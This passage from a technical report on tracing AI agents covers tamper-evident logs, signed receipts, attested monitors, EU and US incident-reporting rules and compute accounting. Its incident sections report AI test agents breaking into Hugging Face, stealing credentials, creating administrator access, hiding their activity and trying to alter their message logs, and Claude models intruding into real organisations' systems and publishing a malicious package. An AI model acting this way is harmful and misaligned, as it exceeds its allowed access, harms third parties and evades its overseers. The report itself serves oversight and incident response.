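1. N1 sends the digest of record 431 to the log service.
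2. The service returns a signed timestamp, which is a receipt and a promise to add the entry.
3. The service hashes each entry to make a *leaf*: leaf = H(0x00 ∥ entry).
4. It hashes neighbouring leaves in pairs, then pairs of those results, until one digest remains, the *root*. Each step is node = H(0x01 ∥ left ∥ right).
5. It signs the root and the number of entries. This signed statement is a *tree head*.

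The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent anyone from passing off the hash of a pair as an entry. A log with seven entries looks like this:

```
              root
            /      \
          k          l
        /   \       /  \
       g     h     i    j
      / \   / \   / \   |
     a   b c   d e   f  |
     1   2 3   4 5   6  7
```

Suppose record 431 is entry 4. To prove that the entry is in the log, the service sends the clinic the digests c, g and l. The clinic computes d from its own copy of the entry, hashes c with d to get h, hashes g with h to get k, and hashes k with l to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the entry is in the log. The service can't make up c, g and l to fit a missing entry, because nobody knows a practical way to find inputs that produce a chosen digest.

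A *consistency proof* shows that the service has only added entries since an earlier tree head. Suppose the clinic saved the root, the hash of g and c, when the log had three entries. The service now sends c, d, g and l. The clinic uses g and c to recompute the old root, and all four to recompute the new one. If both match the signed roots, the first three entries are unchanged and in the same order.

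These proofs stay small as the log grows. In a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, an inclusion proof needs 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Sending every leaf digest instead would take about 34 MB. A consistency proof for the same log needs at most 21 digests, or 672 bytes. Doubling the number of entries adds only one digest to the maximum size of each proof.

Laurie and colleagues intended browsers to eventually refuse certificates that were not in a log, which would force authorities to log them. The laboratory could similarly refuse any request from N1 that arrived without a log timestamp. It could act on a timestamped request immediately and ask for an inclusion proof later. If the service then failed to produce one, the timestamp would be evidence that the service had broken its promise.

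A timestamp also helps if someone steals N1's key. The thief can sign a false record and date it last month, but can't get a timestamp from last month for it.

### Missing records, false records and divided logs

A log can only preserve what someone submits, so Provider B could try to hide the booking by withholding record 431. N1's records in the log would then skip from 430 to 432, showing that something was missing. Provider B could close the gap by renumbering the later records before signing them, but the laboratory would still have N1's signed request numbered 431, which wouldn't match the log.

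The laboratory should also send a signed receipt for each request directly to the clinic. If the receipt goes only through Provider B, Provider B can discard it.

Gaps in the numbering don't reveal records missing from the end of the log. If the log stops at record 430, the clinic can't tell whether later records were deleted or N1 has done nothing since. The clinic can have N1 report its latest record number each time it renews its hourly credential, so that if those records were later dropped, the clinic would see a gap. These checks would not catch an action with no outside recipient, such as copying the patient list to another disk at Provider B. To catch such actions, the clinic would need protected software that records every action before allowing it.

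Provider B can also submit a false record. It might write V1 in the weights field while running the quantised V2, and the log would preserve the false entry just as it would a true one. The laboratory's receipt could expose a false time or an altered request, but the laboratory doesn't know which weights produced the request. To check the weights, the clinic would have to rely on attestation or recompute the answer. Still, Provider B couldn't change the record after the clinic found the discrepancy, and the false entry would carry Provider B's signature.

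Third, the log service could help Provider B by keeping two versions of the log, showing the clinic's auditor one with record 431 and the laboratory one without it. Each version has valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can do this and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Their specification does not cover the remedy.

One remedy is to appoint *witnesses*, independent organisations that each keep the latest tree head they have seen. Before signing a new tree head, a witness requires a consistency proof linking it to the old one, so an honest witness that has signed one version will never sign the other. Suppose the log has five witnesses and the laboratory accepts only tree heads signed by at least four. Two versions would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. The clinic should choose witnesses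 with no business ties to Provider B or to one another.

### Requests that pass through other companies

N1's request goes straight to the laboratory, but many requests pass through a reseller or a *gateway*, which is software that forwards requests and may alter them. Guan (2026) reports in *AEX* that the audit in *Real Money, Fake Models* found 17 unofficial services of this kind in 187 research papers. AEX is a proposed addition to existing model services that would let each company on the route sign a record of what it did.

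Suppose the clinic's chat assistant reaches Provider B through a reseller. The reseller adds a line to the prompt and collects the answer into one message instead of streaming it word by word.

| Link | What it signs |
|---|---|
| The clinic's software | Nothing, but it chooses which parts of the request the signatures must cover and adds a random number |
| The reseller, on the way in | Digests of the request before and after the change, and the name of the rule it applied |
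| Provider B | Digests of the request and of its complete answer |
| The reseller, on the way out | Digests of the answer before and after the change, and the name of the rule |
| The last link, here the reseller again | A statement tying the clinic's original request to the final answer, with the earlier receipts attached |

The clinic checks that each receipt starts from the digest where the previous one ended. The clinic can also mark the signatures as required, and a service that can't supply them should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

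An answer that arrives in pieces needs more care, because someone could drop the last few. AEX adds each piece to a running digest:

chain_i = H(chain_(i−1) ∥ H_i)

Here H_i is a digest of piece i and its position. The service signs the final value and may also sign intermediate ones, which let the clinic tell which part of the answer is genuine if the connection fails partway through. Guan forbids intermediate signatures once a gateway has rewritten the answer, because they would cover text that the customer never received.

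Guan is explicit about what AEX doesn't prove:

- that the answer is true
- that the service used particular weights or hardware
- that the service added no hidden prompt, document search or policy
- that the customer can see every intermediate version of the answer
- that a change by an approved company was correct, reasonable or as small as possible

A signature from a dishonest company also proves only that the company signed. The clinic should insist on a receipt from Provider B, because otherwise the reseller could answer with its own cheap model and sign for the whole exchange.

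The last item on the list matters because a reseller that wanted to steer patients to a particular laboratory could get a genuine answer from Provider B and then rewrite it completely. If the clinic had authorized the reseller to change answers, every signature would still be valid. The clinic would be safer approving only changes it can check, such as joining the pieces of an answer together, and asking for the original answer as well.

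The evidence that AEX works is preliminary. Guan ran a prototype on one computer, with a simulator instead of a language model. All 100 timed runs passed verification, which took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds depending on the scenario. The test suggests that speed won't be the obstacle, but it doesn't show that several companies' systems would work together.

### Signing every step of an agent's run

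For an agent, a record of the steps it took may be more useful than a record of its final answer. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built a system that records each step inside protected hardware. They designed it for *regulatory sandboxes*, controlled settings where a company tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before releasing it.

1. A planning model reads the user's request, before the agent has seen any outside text, and lists the tool calls it expects.
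2. A second model carries out the task and proposes one tool call at a time.
3. A monitor compares each proposed call with the plan and other rules. It then allows the call or blocks it.
4. The monitor records the call, the checks and the result, including any call that it blocked.
5. At the end, the hardware signs a summary of the whole run.

Each step i has a digest m_i and a sequence number seq_i. The monitor combines them in a chain:

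c_i = H(c_(i−1) ∥ seq_i ∥ m_i)

A second digest covers which step led to which and which sub-agents took part in the run, so a regulator can detect a missing sub-agent as well as a missing step. The record also ties each model call to a digest of the model's weights. These are most of the fields in N1's record, but protected software writes them here, not the host.

KNOX signs each step with a key created inside the protected environment, because having the processor produce an attestation report for every step would be slow. One report at the end certifies both the key and the summary. Producing that report took about 4 milliseconds, and all the recording and checking together added less than 1% to the running time.

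This figure excludes the overhead of running the models in confidential mode, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks, according to Duddu and colleagues.

In tests with simulated tools, the monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan. It was less reliable at judging whether an action broke privacy law, because a language model made that decision. With one of the three agent models, the monitor let through about 18% of the disclosures it should have blocked. The researchers exclude physical attacks on the machine.

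KNOX would need changes to suit N1. The monitor requires each call to match the plan exactly, including its settings, but the plan can't specify which appointment N1 will request until the laboratory says what is free. The hardware also signs only when a run ends, but N1 works for weeks. The clinic could treat each booking as a separate run.

Even then, Provider B could withhold the record of an entire run, or repeat a run until it went well and hand over only the last record. To prevent this, the clinic could number the runs and log the start of each before the agent acts.

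### How long to keep the records

The EU AI Act sets minimum periods for keeping records of high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education and access to essential services. An ordinary booking assistant probably isn't high-risk, but one that decides which emergency patients doctors see first might be.

Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists minimum fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result, only for certain biometric systems. The article doesn't require a model version, a digest or protection against later changes, so a plain log file on the host's disk might well satisfy it.

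The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market its "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". Article 19 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* sets out the matching duty for deployers. Both duties cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If Provider B holds the logs and is neither provider nor deployer in the Act's sense, these two articles don't require it to keep them. The operator should write that duty into its contract with the host or, better, keep its own copy of the logs.

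None of this applies yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026. Under the final text from the Council of the EU, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

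The six-month minimum is short for a fault that people may be slow to notice. Suppose an agent wrongly cancels a patient's blood test on 10 January, and the patient finds out at a check-up in November. A company that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have deleted them on 10 July. The same text lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain data, but an order in November can't recover logs that were already deleted. The Act sets a longer period for a system's technical documentation, ten years according to the vendor Flux Point Studios.

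Storage costs are a poor reason to delete N1's records early. If each record takes 2 KB and the clinic's agents produce 1,000 a day, ten years of records come to 7.3 GB. The clinic also has to keep the old public keys, since nobody can check the old signatures without them.

Privacy is a better reason to delete the full text of patients' requests. The clinic could keep the records for ten years and the text for perhaps two, and stop deleting anything about an instance as soon as someone complains about it. Once the text is gone, the clinic can use its digest only to verify a copy that someone else kept, and only if the clinic still has the random string it added before hashing.

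## Using identifiers to report and investigate incidents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the model repository Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't find evidence that the agents were its own until 20 July. By then Hugging Face had thousands of log entries about the attack and OpenAI had records of its test runs. But the companies had no common identifier for the agents, so they had to use other details to connect the attack to the tests.

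### How two companies matched their records

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The company still didn't know which model the agents ran on, or even whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

An identifier would probably have changed little at this point, because the agents had left their permitted environment and were using other people's credentials. Such an agent doesn't have to present its own identifier, and a log of the credentials it used identifies the people it took them from.

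OpenAI's technical report covers the following days. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. They linked it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, but saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July, three details matched:

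- OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials in its response to the attack.
- Hugging Face had come across the hostname of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.
- Hugging Face had also come across the same outside account.

Each detail alone could have misled an investigator. Stolen credentials can pass from one thief to another. The outside account belonged to someone whose login had leaked, so its registered owner was not the attacker. The hostname identified a company but not a specific agent. Together, the three details were good evidence that both companies were investigating the same attack.

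Identifiers could have helped more inside OpenAI. If software at the edge of its network had recorded an instance identifier with every outgoing request in OpenAI's own log, staff could have looked up the times of the attack and found the agents responsible. The agents couldn't have left out the identifier, because the network software would have added it. But OpenAI would still have needed a reason to search, such as the hostname from Hugging Face.

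Such a search was harder for OpenAI because, until early July, many of its workloads used the same login for an internal service that supplied software packages. Investigators couldn't tell from the login alone which agent had done what. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after agents had compromised the service. Separate logins would have distinguished the agents as long as the agents used them, but some agents later created administrator credentials, which would have let them act under other names.

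The agents also had names of their own. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes one that called itself PHASEONE[BIG] and often assigned other agents to hide their activities. Such a name can help an investigator follow the agents' messages, but another agent could have used the same name. Records made by software outside the agents' control are better evidence. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to tamper with their message logs, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see.

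Identification also achieves little if nobody acts on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

### The checkpoint that kept running

By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all workloads that used the main model's family, and had locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved set of weights) from the same family. This checkpoint had received little traffic.

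A search for the main model's digest would not have found this checkpoint, because its weights were different. OpenAI would have needed a manifest for each checkpoint identifying its parent, and a central list with an entry for every time a machine loaded any weights. Staff could then have searched for every running deployment descended from a given checkpoint. The search would have included deployments with little traffic, because loading the weights would have created an entry, but it would have missed any machine that didn't report to the list.

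Stopping one family of models would not have stopped everything, either. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and on 19 July, agents running a third model recovered material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI is now building tools to halt test workloads by workload type, agent type or task. It would be sensible for these tools to halt workloads by model weights and their ancestors too, because responders may not know at first whether the model or the test is at fault.

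### Intrusions that the victims had not noticed

The OpenAI case prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, Claude had gained unauthorised access to a different organisation's real systems. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July. By the time of its post, it had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, and was still trying to contact the third.

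An identifier in the victims' logs would not have alerted them, because they weren't looking. The search depended on Anthropic's transcripts. But once Anthropic had warned the victims, a run identifier and exact times could have helped them find the right entries in logs up to three months old, if they had kept those logs.

The three incidents involved six runs and three models. Four of the runs, all using Claude Opus 4.7, affected the same organisation. An incident report therefore needs to allow for multiple instances, with the model version listed for each. In the OpenAI case, the list would have had about 700 entries, based on METR's count of the agents that joined the attack.

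In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 used a free email address to open an account on a public software registry, then published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems. An investigator could have traced the package to the account, but here too, the account would not have helped without the developer's records.

The runs also show that a configuration identifier can be precise but reflect false information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection open. A digest of the prompt would have preserved the false statement. For settings as important as network access, the configuration record should include both what the operator intended and what someone measured on the machine.

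### What reporting laws require

Each of the main reporting rules has its own deadline, and they differ even more in how precisely a company must identify the model.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Details of the model or system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Name, model, serial number, software version and others, in the draft form |
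| EU Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk that have signed it | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The model involved |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None in the law's list |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None in the law's list |

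Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, companies must report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation page, gave August 2026 as the starting date. The EU has since postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, but Article 73 is in a different chapter, so companies should check whether the postponement covers incident reports.

The Commission's draft form, *Reporting Template* (2025), has the most detailed identification fields of the four rules. It seems to have been written with physical products in mind, since it asks for a lot or batch number and a firmware version. If the booking agent were a high-risk system, the clinic could fill in the form like this:

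| Field in the draft form | What the clinic could enter |
|---|---|
| EU database registration ID | The system's registration number |
| System name | Booking assistant |
| Model | V1, with the digest of its manifest |
| Serial number | N1's random string |
| Lot or batch number | D3, since all copies in a deployment share a set-up |
| Software version | C3, with the digest of its manifest |
| Firmware version | The processor's firmware version, from Provider B |

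These choices are reasonable, but another company might put its deployment under "serial number" and the name of its app under "model". An authority searching the forms for a shared fault could then miss the connection. The form's section on the system also has no field for the host. Adding instructions that define each field for software, along with fields for the host and the parent model, would fix most of these problems.

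Companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

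Companies can group similar incidents in one report if they submit it by the deadline for the earliest incident. This makes version identifiers more useful, because a company needs to know what incidents have in common to group them sensibly. act legal would also expect the form to show clearly whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

The two American laws require much less detail. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, California's law requires four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists the same four for the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer could provide everything on either list without saying which of its models was involved.

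Both laws require the state to set up a reporting mechanism that includes these items, and neither forbids further questions. California already runs an online portal for developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Either state could add a field for the model version and its digest. The digest wouldn't reveal the weights, so trade secrecy is a weak objection to this.

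These laws do not cover every serious incident. According to the National Law Review's summary, California's definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls. It does not list breaking into another company's systems as an incident by itself.

If the Hugging Face attack had qualified, the deadlines would have depended on when OpenAI learned of its role. Counting from 20 July, California's 15 days would have ended on 4 August. If New York's law had been in force, its 72 hours would have ended on 23 July, six days before OpenAI shut down the last checkpoint. With the shorter deadline, the authorities get information sooner, but the first report is more likely to be incomplete. Both laws allow, but do not require, a developer to amend its report.

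Late identification also delays reports when the deadline runs from discovery. Anthropic found its April incident in late July, so a report 15 days after discovery would have arrived more than three months after the event. A faster way to trace agents would speed up reporting more than cutting a few days from the deadline.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a common reporting framework so that governments can collect comparable information about incidents. The framework is voluntary and sets no legal deadline. The European Commission has said it wants its own reports to align with it. If governments adopt common fields, including an agreed format for model versions would help, because two countries could otherwise record the same model under different names.

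### What public records leave out

Most people will never see the official reports, because California and New York exempt them from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised, combined information. A clinic that wants to know whether its model has caused trouble elsewhere must rely largely on companies' own disclosures and on public databases.

The AI Incident Database, the best known of these, collects news articles and other reports about harm from AI. An entry usually gives a date, a short description, the alleged developer and deployer, and the people or groups harmed. Some entries also name the system, typically by a product name such as ChatGPT. Editors can rarely record the exact version because the reports they work from rarely give it.

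This is enough to count incidents by company or type of harm, but not to tell whether two incidents had the same cause. An entry about GPT-4o from the last week of April 2025 could refer to either of two sets of weights and at least two system prompts. A database could add an optional field for identifiers, but the field would stay mostly empty until companies gave identifiers to their users.

### An incident report for the booking agent

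Suppose that on the Thursday of week three, N1 cancels a blood test that the patient wanted to keep. The patient finds out in week five, and the laboratory complains to the clinic. N1 is still at Provider B, but Provider B quantised the weights in week four and offers no hardware attestation.

Probably none of the four rules in the table would apply, because an ordinary booking assistant isn't likely to be high-risk and the clinic isn't a frontier developer. The clinic should still write a report so that the laboratory, Provider B and its own auditor know which system to look at. The identification part could look like this.

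| Field | Entry | How an investigator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Status of report | Initial, version 1 | The clinic's signature |
| Event | Record 466, Thursday of week three, 10:20:00 UTC | The laboratory's receipt and the transparency log |
| Instance | N1's random string, with handover number 2 | N1's signature on the request |
| Operator | The clinic, with a contact who can stop the agent | N1's credential and the clinic's domain |
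| Host at the time | Provider B | Provider B's signature on record 466 |
| Deployment at the time | D3 | The signed deployment record |
| Weights at the time | V1, descended from V0 | Provider B's statement only |
| Configuration at the time | C3, with separate digests for the prompt, tools and serving software | The clinic's files for the prompt and tools; Provider B's statement for the software |
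| Running now | N1 on D4, with V2 and C4 | N1's latest credential |
| Other known copies | Saved state from the handover at both providers; V1's files at both | The clinic's handover records, which may be incomplete |
| Action so far | N1 may no longer cancel appointments | The clinic's change record |

The incident report has separate entries for the time of the incident and for the present, because someone who filled it in by looking at the running agent would write D4 and V2. Investigators would then test weights that didn't exist when N1 cancelled the blood test.

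The third column matters because some entries are much better supported than others. N1's signature and the laboratory's receipt are good evidence that N1 sent the request, but only Provider B vouches for the weights. The clinic should mark an entry that rests only on a provider's word as a claim, and write "unknown" where it has no evidence, so that nobody later mistakes a guess for a finding. It can leave out the patient's name, since the laboratory can find the appointment from the record number and time.

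### Finding the host and the cause

The investigator can start with the original request, which the laboratory has. N1's credential identifies D3 and Provider B, and Provider B signed record 466, so Provider B would find it hard to deny its role. The investigator can then ask Provider B which physical machine handled the request and what else went wrong on that machine.

Provider B's involvement doesn't mean it caused the error. The investigator could check a week of cancellations on each of the last three deployments.

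| Deployment | Host | Weights | Cancellations | Wrong cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2 | Provider A | V1 | 140 | 1 |
| D3 | Provider B | V1 | 140 | 9 |
| D4 | Provider B | V2 | 140 | 10 |

D2 and D3 had ten errors between them. If both were equally prone to errors, each error would be about as likely to fall on one as on the other, and the chance that at least nine would fall on D3 is

(10 + 1) / 2^10 ≈ 0.011

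or about 1%. So the rise is probably real. The declared weights and the prompt were the same in both weeks, so they can't explain it alone. Quantisation can't explain it either, if Provider B really began in week four.

The remaining possible causes are Provider B's serving software, its processors, and anything else that changed in week three, such as the laboratory's booking system. The investigator can test the software by using it to run V1 on another company's machines and replaying the same tasks. The clinic can check whether Provider B had started quantising early by recomputing a sample of D3's answers with V1 and V2, if the clinic chose the random seeds. If the answers fit V2 much better, the entry for the weights was false.

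### Finding other instances with the same fault

Which records to search depends on the suspected cause.

| Suspected cause | What to search for | Who can search |
|---|---|---|
| False information in N1's memory | N1's saved states, and any agents started from them | The clinic |
| The prompt or tools | Every configuration that contains the same prompt or tool digest | The clinic |
| Provider B's serving software | Every deployment with that software version, including other customers' | Provider B |
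| The clinic's fine-tuning | V1 and its descendants, such as V2 | The clinic and its hosts |
| The developer's original weights | V0 and its declared descendants | The developer, model repositories and hosts |

Searching only for C3's digest would miss D2 and D4, even though they use the same prompt, because any difference in a configuration changes the digest of the whole. The report lists the parts separately so that the clinic can search for the prompt's own digest and find every deployment that uses the prompt.

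If the serving software is at fault, the clinic can't find the other victims itself. It can send Provider B the software's digest and a short description of the error, and Provider B can warn its other customers without revealing who they are. But Provider B has a reason to keep quiet, so the clinic might also tell the software's developers.

A fault in V0 would spread furthest. The developer may not know who has downloaded V0, but it can publish V0's digest with a warning. Operators could then check their manifests for the digest, though this would find only models whose publishers have declared V0 as their parent.

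### Stopping every known copy

The clinic has to decide what to stop before it sends any orders. If Provider B's software caused the errors, stopping V1 everywhere would shut down deployments that work properly. If V1 itself is dangerous, stopping only N1 would leave the chat assistant running on a model derived from the same weights.

Suppose the investigator concludes that V1 and V2 share a serious fault. The clinic could proceed as follows:

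1. It asks each host to preserve N1's current state, the logs and one copy of each set of weights in restricted storage. OpenAI similarly isolated the affected checkpoints and removed the copies from their original research locations.
2. It stops renewing credentials for any instance that uses V1 or V2, so the last one expires within an hour.
3. It sends both providers a signed stop order with the digests of V1 and V2, the deployments it knows about and a deadline.
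4. Each host stops the running copies, then searches its storage, scheduled jobs and automatic scaling settings. Otherwise the platform might start a new copy a few minutes later.
5. Each host blocks the listed digests, so that its loading software refuses them in future.
6. Each host returns a signed list of what it stopped and when, and the clinic compares this with its own records.

The comparison in step 6 could catch a case like OpenAI's last checkpoint. Suppose the clinic's signing service issued credentials to twelve copies of the chat assistant on D4, numbered D4/1 to D4/12, and Provider B reports stopping eleven. The clinic can ask about the twelfth even if that copy rarely answered a patient. Provider A should also appear in the results, because it held V1's files until week three and may have kept a backup.

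Someone could get around a block on the weights' digest by changing the weights slightly, so the stop order should include every known descendant and forbid hosts from converting the files. A host that ignores the order can still run a private copy, and a copy that never requested a credential won't be on the clinic's list.

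## Counting compute across providers

Even when nothing has gone wrong, a regulator can use the clinic's records of where its model has run to add up the model's computation across cloud providers. Providers already measure their customers' usage for billing, but they often don't know which model a customer is running.

*Training compute* is the number of operations, usually single multiplications or additions, that go into making a model's weights. Lawmakers use it to decide which models need extra safeguards, because models that take more computation to train tend to be more capable, and developers can estimate the figure before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one at present.

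*Inference compute* is the number of operations a model uses to answer requests. It rarely affects which legal duties apply, but it shows how much people use a model, and therefore how many people a fault could affect.

### Two ways to estimate compute

One method starts from the size of the model. To process a token, a language model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. During training, it also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. This gives

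training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × P × T

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and T is the number of tokens the model reads and writes in use.

Suppose the developer trained V0, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The clinic then fine-tuned it on 1 billion tokens, and the booking assistant processed 2 billion tokens at Provider A.

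| Activity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training V0 | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning V0 to make V1 | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) | 4.2 × 10^20 |
| Serving V1 at Provider A | 2 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^9) | 2.8 × 10^20 |

The clinic's fine-tuning added less than 0.01% to the computation already in V0.

The other method starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

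Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the work actually achieves. Suppose Provider A's records show that the assistant ran on eight NVIDIA H100 chips for 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, at 10% utilisation. The Commission puts the H100's peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second, so the total is

8 × 360,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.10 ≈ 2.85 × 10^20

This is within 2% of the estimate from the tokens, but the match depends on the utilisation figure. If true utilisation were 20%, the hardware estimate would double. The Commission assumes 50% in its training examples, but utilisation is often lower in inference because the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory.

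The hardware records set an upper limit on the compute used, even without a reliable utilisation figure. At full speed, those eight chips could perform 2.85 × 10^21 operations in 100 hours, enough for V1 to process about 20 billion tokens.

Both methods need some care:

- Some models use only part of their weights for each token. For these, P should be the number of parameters in use, not the total.
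- With very long inputs, a model does extra work to compare each token with earlier ones. The simple formulas leave this out.
- A host can save its calculations for text that appears in every conversation, such as the clinic's system prompt, and reuse them. The token formula then overstates the work.
- The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so quantising V1 to 8 bits doesn't change the estimate from tokens. But an H100 can perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast, so an auditor who kept using 989 trillion as the peak speed would get half the right answer.

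### Adding up the clinic's usage

After the move, the assistant processes another 3 billion tokens at Provider B, which takes 4.2 × 10^20 operations. Suppose 2 billion of those tokens went through deployment D3 and the other 1 billion through D4, which runs the quantised version.

| Host | Deployments | Version | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | D1 and D2 | V1 | 2 billion | 2.8 × 10^20 |
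| Provider B | D3 | V1 | 2 billion | 2.8 × 10^20 |
| Provider B | D4 | V2 | 1 billion | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Total | | | 5 billion | 7.0 × 10^20 |

Without shared identifiers, a regulator might see only a "booking-assistant" at one company and a model with a different name at the other, and never add their compute together. Even a regulator who searched for V1's digest would find only 5.6 × 10^20 operations and miss a fifth of the total, unless they also followed the declared link from V2 to V1.

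Double counting is just as easy. If the clinic reached Provider B through a reseller, and both companies reported the same 3 billion tokens, the regulator's total would rise to 1.12 × 10^21. If both reports included the deployment identifier and the dates, the regulator could see that they cover the same work.

Double counting training compute could have legal consequences. Suppose two companies host the same model, and each reports that it took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train. Adding the two figures would give 1.26 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold for the most closely regulated models. But copying weights involves no training, so the regulator should count the training of each version once, however many companies host it.

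Merging two models can lead to the same mistake. If another clinic had also fine-tuned V0, merging its model with V1 would produce a model with two parents and one shared ancestor. The Commission wants developers to include the compute behind all the weights they combine, but its rule doesn't mention shared ancestors. Counting V0's compute twice would make little sense, and the links between manifests would show that both parents came from V0.

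### The thresholds in force

The EU and California both use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties.

| Threshold | Source | What it means | The clinic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Commission guidelines | A model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, is probably a general-purpose model | V0 is above it |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | V0 is below it |
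| One-third of the original model's compute | Commission guidelines | A company that modifies a model takes on a model provider's duties | V1 is far below it |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | The model is a frontier model | V0 is below it |

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can change it without new legislation. A developer that expects to cross it must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training hasn't finished. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can fine companies that break these rules, according to its *General FAQ*.

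Developers generally have to count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model generated 1 billion tokens, and the developer trained it on a tenth of them. Generating the tokens would take 1.4 × 10^20 operations and training on the selected ones would take 4.2 × 10^19, so an estimate based only on the training tokens would leave out about three-quarters of these operations.

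Developers can leave out of the count safety tests, failed experiments whose only benefit was what staff learned, and the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. They can also leave out the training of a larger model whose answers they use to teach a smaller one. This exclusion seems generous, since the smaller model may get much of its ability from the larger one.

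Developers can use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. V0 would stay below the threshold even if its true total were 30% higher, at 8.2 × 10^24. But a developer that reported 8 × 10^24 could have used 1.04 × 10^25, so regulators should look more closely at estimates just below the threshold.

The one-third rule applies to companies that modify someone else's model. A third of V0's compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 5,000 times what the clinic used. The clinic would have had to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed it. If a company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is instead one-third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 for others. The clinic would also be well below the lower of these, 3.3 × 10^22.

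The rule could leave a gap when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose one company continued training V0 with 2.0 × 10^24 operations, and a second company trained the resulting model with another 2.0 × 10^24. Neither would have used more than a third of the compute used to train the model it started with, but the final model's total would be 1.03 × 10^25. It is unclear who would have to notify the Commission. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the second company had changed the model significantly. But it would need to know about both steps, which is another reason to record each version's parent.

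The Commission's term "model" can also cover several versions with different identifiers. If V0's developer fine-tunes V0, the result has a new digest, but the Commission still considers it the same model. The records therefore have to show who made each version and what it came from.

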